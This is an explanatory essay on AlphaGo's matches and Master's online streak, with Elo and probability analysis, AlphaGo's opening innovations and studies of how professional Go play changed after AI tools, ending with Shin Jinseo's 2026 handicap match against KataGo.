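The probability of Lee losing 4–1 to AlphaGo was 0.00045 if he had a 90 percent chance of winning each game, 0.156 if he had a 50 percent chance and 0.41 if he had a 20 percent chance. The result was therefore about 900 times as likely if his chance was 20 percent as if it was 90 percent.

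A forecaster could have avoided most of this penalty without foreseeing AlphaGo's improvement. Someone who in February had thought Firebrand's two possibilities equally likely might have given Lee a 0.9 chance of winning each game if the program had barely improved and a 0.2 chance if it had improved greatly. Lee's chance of winning the match would then have been about 52 percent, for a Brier score of 0.28, and the probability of a 4–1 loss about 20 percent. Hajin Lee's estimate of 50 percent was very close to what an outsider could justify. The confident professionals had judged the first possibility well but given almost no weight to the second.

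One match cannot support a finer ranking than this. The result was only 2.6 times as likely at p = 0.2 as at p = 0.5, and hardly more likely at 0.2 than at 0.3 (0.41 against 0.36), so it cannot show which of two cautious forecasters had the better estimate. Scoring forecasts on a single result also favors overconfident forecasters who happen to be right, since anyone certain that AlphaGo would win gets a perfect score of zero, whatever their reasons. One member of Life in 19x19 who expected AlphaGo to win gave as his first reason that Google had no intention of giving Lee a million dollars, though he also argued, sensibly, that the program would improve before March and Lee would not.

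## What the Master games and later experience show about his praise

Nie's forecast could be checked against a single match, but in his praise he made three broader claims: that humans could no longer beat the programs, that Master had overturned Go tradition, and that players should learn from it. Master's games are evidence mainly about the first two claims, and how professionals have played since then is evidence about the third.

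### Sixty games in seven days

On 29 December 2016 an account called Magister, renamed Master a day later, began beating professionals on the Tygem server. It played about ten games on most days with almost no rest, so many people soon suspected it was a program. It moved to a second server, FoxGo, on 1 January, and by the evening of 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none. Park Junghwan lost to it five times, and Ke Jie and Gu Li lost three times each. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first human to beat it. After the 59th win, a message in the server's chatroom revealed that DeepMind's Aja Huang was operating the account. Demis Hassabis confirmed the same day that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

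Nie played White in game 54, on the last day. Most of the other games had byo-yomi periods of 20 or 30 seconds, but Master offered Nie a minute because of his age (he was 64). He lost by 7.5 points after 254 moves, the widest margin among the 14 of 60 games that went to a final count. The margin is weak evidence of how well he played, since in 45 other games the opponent resigned before the count, and AlphaGo does not try to win by more than it needs.

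Huang and Fan Hui disclosed on 20 January that the operator had entered one move in game 9 and one in game 39 that AlphaGo had not chosen. Master still won both games. Anyone who had searched those two moves for hidden depth was studying the operator's mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat every Master move as a lesson.

### What fast games can show

A short time limit hurts a human more than a program. A professional with 20 seconds for a move has to play largely by intuition and cannot check a long fight, whereas DeepMind measured AlphaGo's ratings at only five seconds a move. The online games could therefore show how much stronger Master was at that pace, but not how the best players would do with hours to think. If Master had the same chance w of winning each game, its chance of winning all 60 was w^60.

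| Master's chance per game | Elo lead this implies | Chance of winning 60 out of 60 | Chance of winning 3 out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 241 | about 1 in 650,000 | 51% |
| 90% | 382 | 0.2% | 73% |
| 95% | 512 | 5% | 86% |
| 99% | 798 | 55% | 97% |

The version that beat Lee Sedol had roughly an 80 percent chance of winning each game against him, and at that rate it would almost never have matched Master's winning streak. Master's chance of winning each game was probably at least 95 percent, which implies a lead of 500 Elo points or more over its typical opponent in fast games.

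Ke played the slow games in Wuzhen in May 2017, with three hours on his clock for each of the three. He lost the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. About an hour into the second game, Hassabis wrote that Ke was playing perfectly by AlphaGo's evaluation, but Ke later lost ground in the lower part of the board. He still had about half an hour left when he resigned the third game.

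Three games are too few to measure the gap. As the table's last column shows, even a program with an 80 percent chance of winning each game would win all three about half the time. But the match did answer the objection that Master had won only because its opponents were rushed. From 2017 on, the match and the online games together make it hard to dispute Nie's view that humans could no longer beat the program on equal terms.

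### Master's rating and the three stones

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Master a rating of 4,858, which is 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. Master's expected score against the older version was therefore

1 / (1 + 10^(−1119/400)) ≈ 0.998

so AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 630.

During the Wuzhen match, DeepMind described Master as three handicap stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Within days, it explained that Master did not have that advantage over top human players, even though AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1. A program can learn to exploit the particular mistakes of an earlier version, and humans may not make the same mistakes.

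DeepMind had also used the figure of three stones for AlphaGo Lee's advantage over AlphaGo Fan, although the rating gap between those two versions was only 595 points. A likely reason for the difference is that stronger players waste less of a head start, so each stone is worth more rating points near the top. We therefore can't work out from the rating or the three stones how large a handicap Ke would have needed in 2017.

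### How the early 3-3 invasion works

Master's results do not prove that its new opening ideas were good, because a player that much stronger than its opponents would have won with traditional openings too. To judge whether Master overturned tradition, one has to look at the moves.

*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains the early invasion at the 3-3 point. Suppose White has a corner stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges. Black plays at 3-3, diagonally underneath it, and White blocks on one side. Black then extends along the other side, beneath White's stones. In the textbook sequence, Black next plays two exchanges, mostly on the second line, that make the corner safe, but White's replies complete the wall that teachers objected to.

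AlphaGo's version leaves out those exchanges. Black's corner is a little less secure, but Black can either escape along the side or play the omitted moves later. If White prevents one, Black does the other, and players call such a pair of options miai. Black has taken the territory, and White's unfinished wall gives only moderate influence.

The old teachers were therefore at least partly right. Baker and Fan argue that the invader can stop before suffering the full disadvantage of the textbook sequence, which they do not defend as an opening move. In this case Master corrected the theory by finding a better continuation, a smaller change than "overturned" suggests.

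Another of their examples is stronger evidence against traditional thinking. In game 24, against Park, Master played six stones in a row along the second line. Go players have a proverb that the fourth line gives influence, the third gives territory and the second gives only defeat. Master gained about four points from the six stones, and White really did get the outside thickness that players prize. But the stones also kept two White groups apart, and Master then reduced White's influence from above and below until Master was winning, so the thickness was worth less than players would have thought.

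AlphaGo made a similar judgement in the "Magic Sword", a family of very complicated joseki. It took territory and gave up access to the outside. This left its opponent with a powerful wall, but one that could become a target if not reinforced. Kim Jiseok soon used the variation in a tournament game and won. Kim had only his own result to consider, whereas Baker worked at DeepMind and Fan was working with it, so they had every reason to show the program at its best.

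Ke, the world's top-ranked player, used Master's ideas against AlphaGo in the first Wuzhen game, less than five months after Master's last online game. He placed his second stone on the 3-3 point of an empty corner, an opening that Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, describe as rare among human players but a favourite of AlphaGo's. On move seven he invaded another corner at 3-3.

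### Nie's praise beside Ke's

Ke's reaction in January 2017 was more extreme than Nie's. He said that after humans had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, computers had shown them to be "completely wrong", and that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Yet he still hoped to win, and said he had one last move to try against AlphaGo. Ke was giving up on human theory before he gave up on winning, whereas Nie seems to have given up hope of a human win first.

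Nie's wording was closer to the truth. Baker and Fan point out that AlphaGo had originally learned from human games, knew modern joseki and usually followed them. This alone doesn't show that the joseki were sound, because AlphaGo could have inherited human errors. But DeepMind's later AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, also arrived at several common joseki in training before it came to prefer other variations. That would be unlikely if humans had been completely wrong.

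Ke once thought AlphaGo had no flaws, but in August 2026 he said on a livestream that even the strongest programs have a blind spot that people can exploit, according to Sanyan Caijing's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

### Whether professionals learned from the programs

Nie was urging players to study AlphaGo's style in January 2017, when all they had to study was a collection of game records. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, tested how much such records helped. They took 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each one, they had the open-source program Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position and evaluate both. The measure was

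gap = value after the program's move − value after the human's move

where value means the estimated chance of winning. The average human move gave up about 3.5 percentage points.

The gap barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee. It narrowed clearly only after Leela Zero became publicly available on 25 October 2017, followed by other programs and teaching tools. Professionals could see which moves AlphaGo had played from its game records, but with Leela Zero they could also try an alternative, see the program's reply and watch the estimated chance of winning change. Almost all the improvement came in the first 50 moves, with no visible gain between moves 51 and 140, where positions are more complicated and rarely repeat.

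Part of the later improvement could be a delayed benefit from studying Master, since new ideas take time to absorb. Shin, Kim and Kim have some evidence against this. Professionals doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve. But soldiers presumably have less time to study Go in any way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. The safest reading is that Nie's advice was right but hard to follow when he gave it.

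Two other studies also found that play improved. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 professional moves and found that quality rose most early in the game, as players' choices came closer to the program's. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, another open-source program, to rate 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. It found that move quality was comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

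They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, so the difference shrank to 0.09. Professionals were also leaving known sequences earlier.

Memorising the computer's novelties probably explains some of the gain, but professionals also seem to have acquired better judgement, which is what Nie later told his students to aim for. When the researchers dropped every human move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody could have memorised. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.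 Adding 600,000 computer moves to the earlier record hardly changed the rise in novelty. It is still unclear whether novelty itself caused the better play.

### Changes that AlphaGo did not start

Professional play was already changing before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network and used KataGo to estimate how much one changes when another does. Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, which is high when a single move can affect many groups at once.

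In professional games, tension was roughly level from 1980 to 2007, began rising after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. The rise began about eight years before the match in Seoul, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, though AlphaGo may have accelerated it. Modern professionals have not simply copied the programs' habits. A mixed group of tournament programs played farther from the previous move than humans did, and less often in contact with enemy stones, but since 2016 professionals have played slightly closer to the previous move and slightly more often in contact.

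AlphaGo's effect on openings also looks smaller over a longer period. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, cites research on four centuries of games, which found that superhuman AI caused only a modest and brief disruption. This is less of a problem for Nie than it seems, because if professionals replaced old joseki with new ones and everyone then learned them, novelty would rise briefly and fall again even though the theory had changed for good. The same review reports that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s, so AI cannot be the only reason for the sameness Nie feared.

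Professionals now spend hours every day playing against AI programs and analysing games with them, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, works with them for more than ten hours a day. His moves match the program's recommendation 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent, so even he plays something else on most moves.

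### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin had lost to Master three games after Nie did. In July 2026 he played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two handicap stones, worth about 17 points at the start. He had five hours a game plus byo-yomi. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, ran on four consumer graphics cards and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Unlike AlphaGo, it considers the expected margin as well as the chance of winning, which is useful when giving a handicap.

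| Date (2026) | Result | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation, 245 moves | KataGo's unexpected opening upset Shin's preparation; a small error at move 90 led to a losing fight |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | Shin survived a middlegame attack and kept his lead through the endgame |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points, 221 moves | Shin avoided complicated fighting and turned a large central framework into territory |

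After the second game, Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*, called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explained that Shin chose a long joseki in that game, Mi Yuting's flying dagger, because it would fill much of the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. The flying dagger grew out of the early 3-3 invasion. Mi had lost to Master by half a point.

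Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, called Shin's match against KataGo the first between the top human and a program that everyone knew to be superhuman. It is also the closest thing to a direct measurement of the gap between them, which DeepMind's three-stone figure could not provide. The gap under these conditions was around two stones, though three games leave a large margin of error, and KataGo would have been stronger with more time or better hardware. The result also does not measure the gap in 2017, because Shin had trained with AI for years and KataGo is not AlphaGo.

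Most professionals underrated Shin's chances, after overrating Lee's ten years earlier. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites a Yonhap report that people in the Korean Go world generally expected Shin to lose the match and thought one win would be a success.
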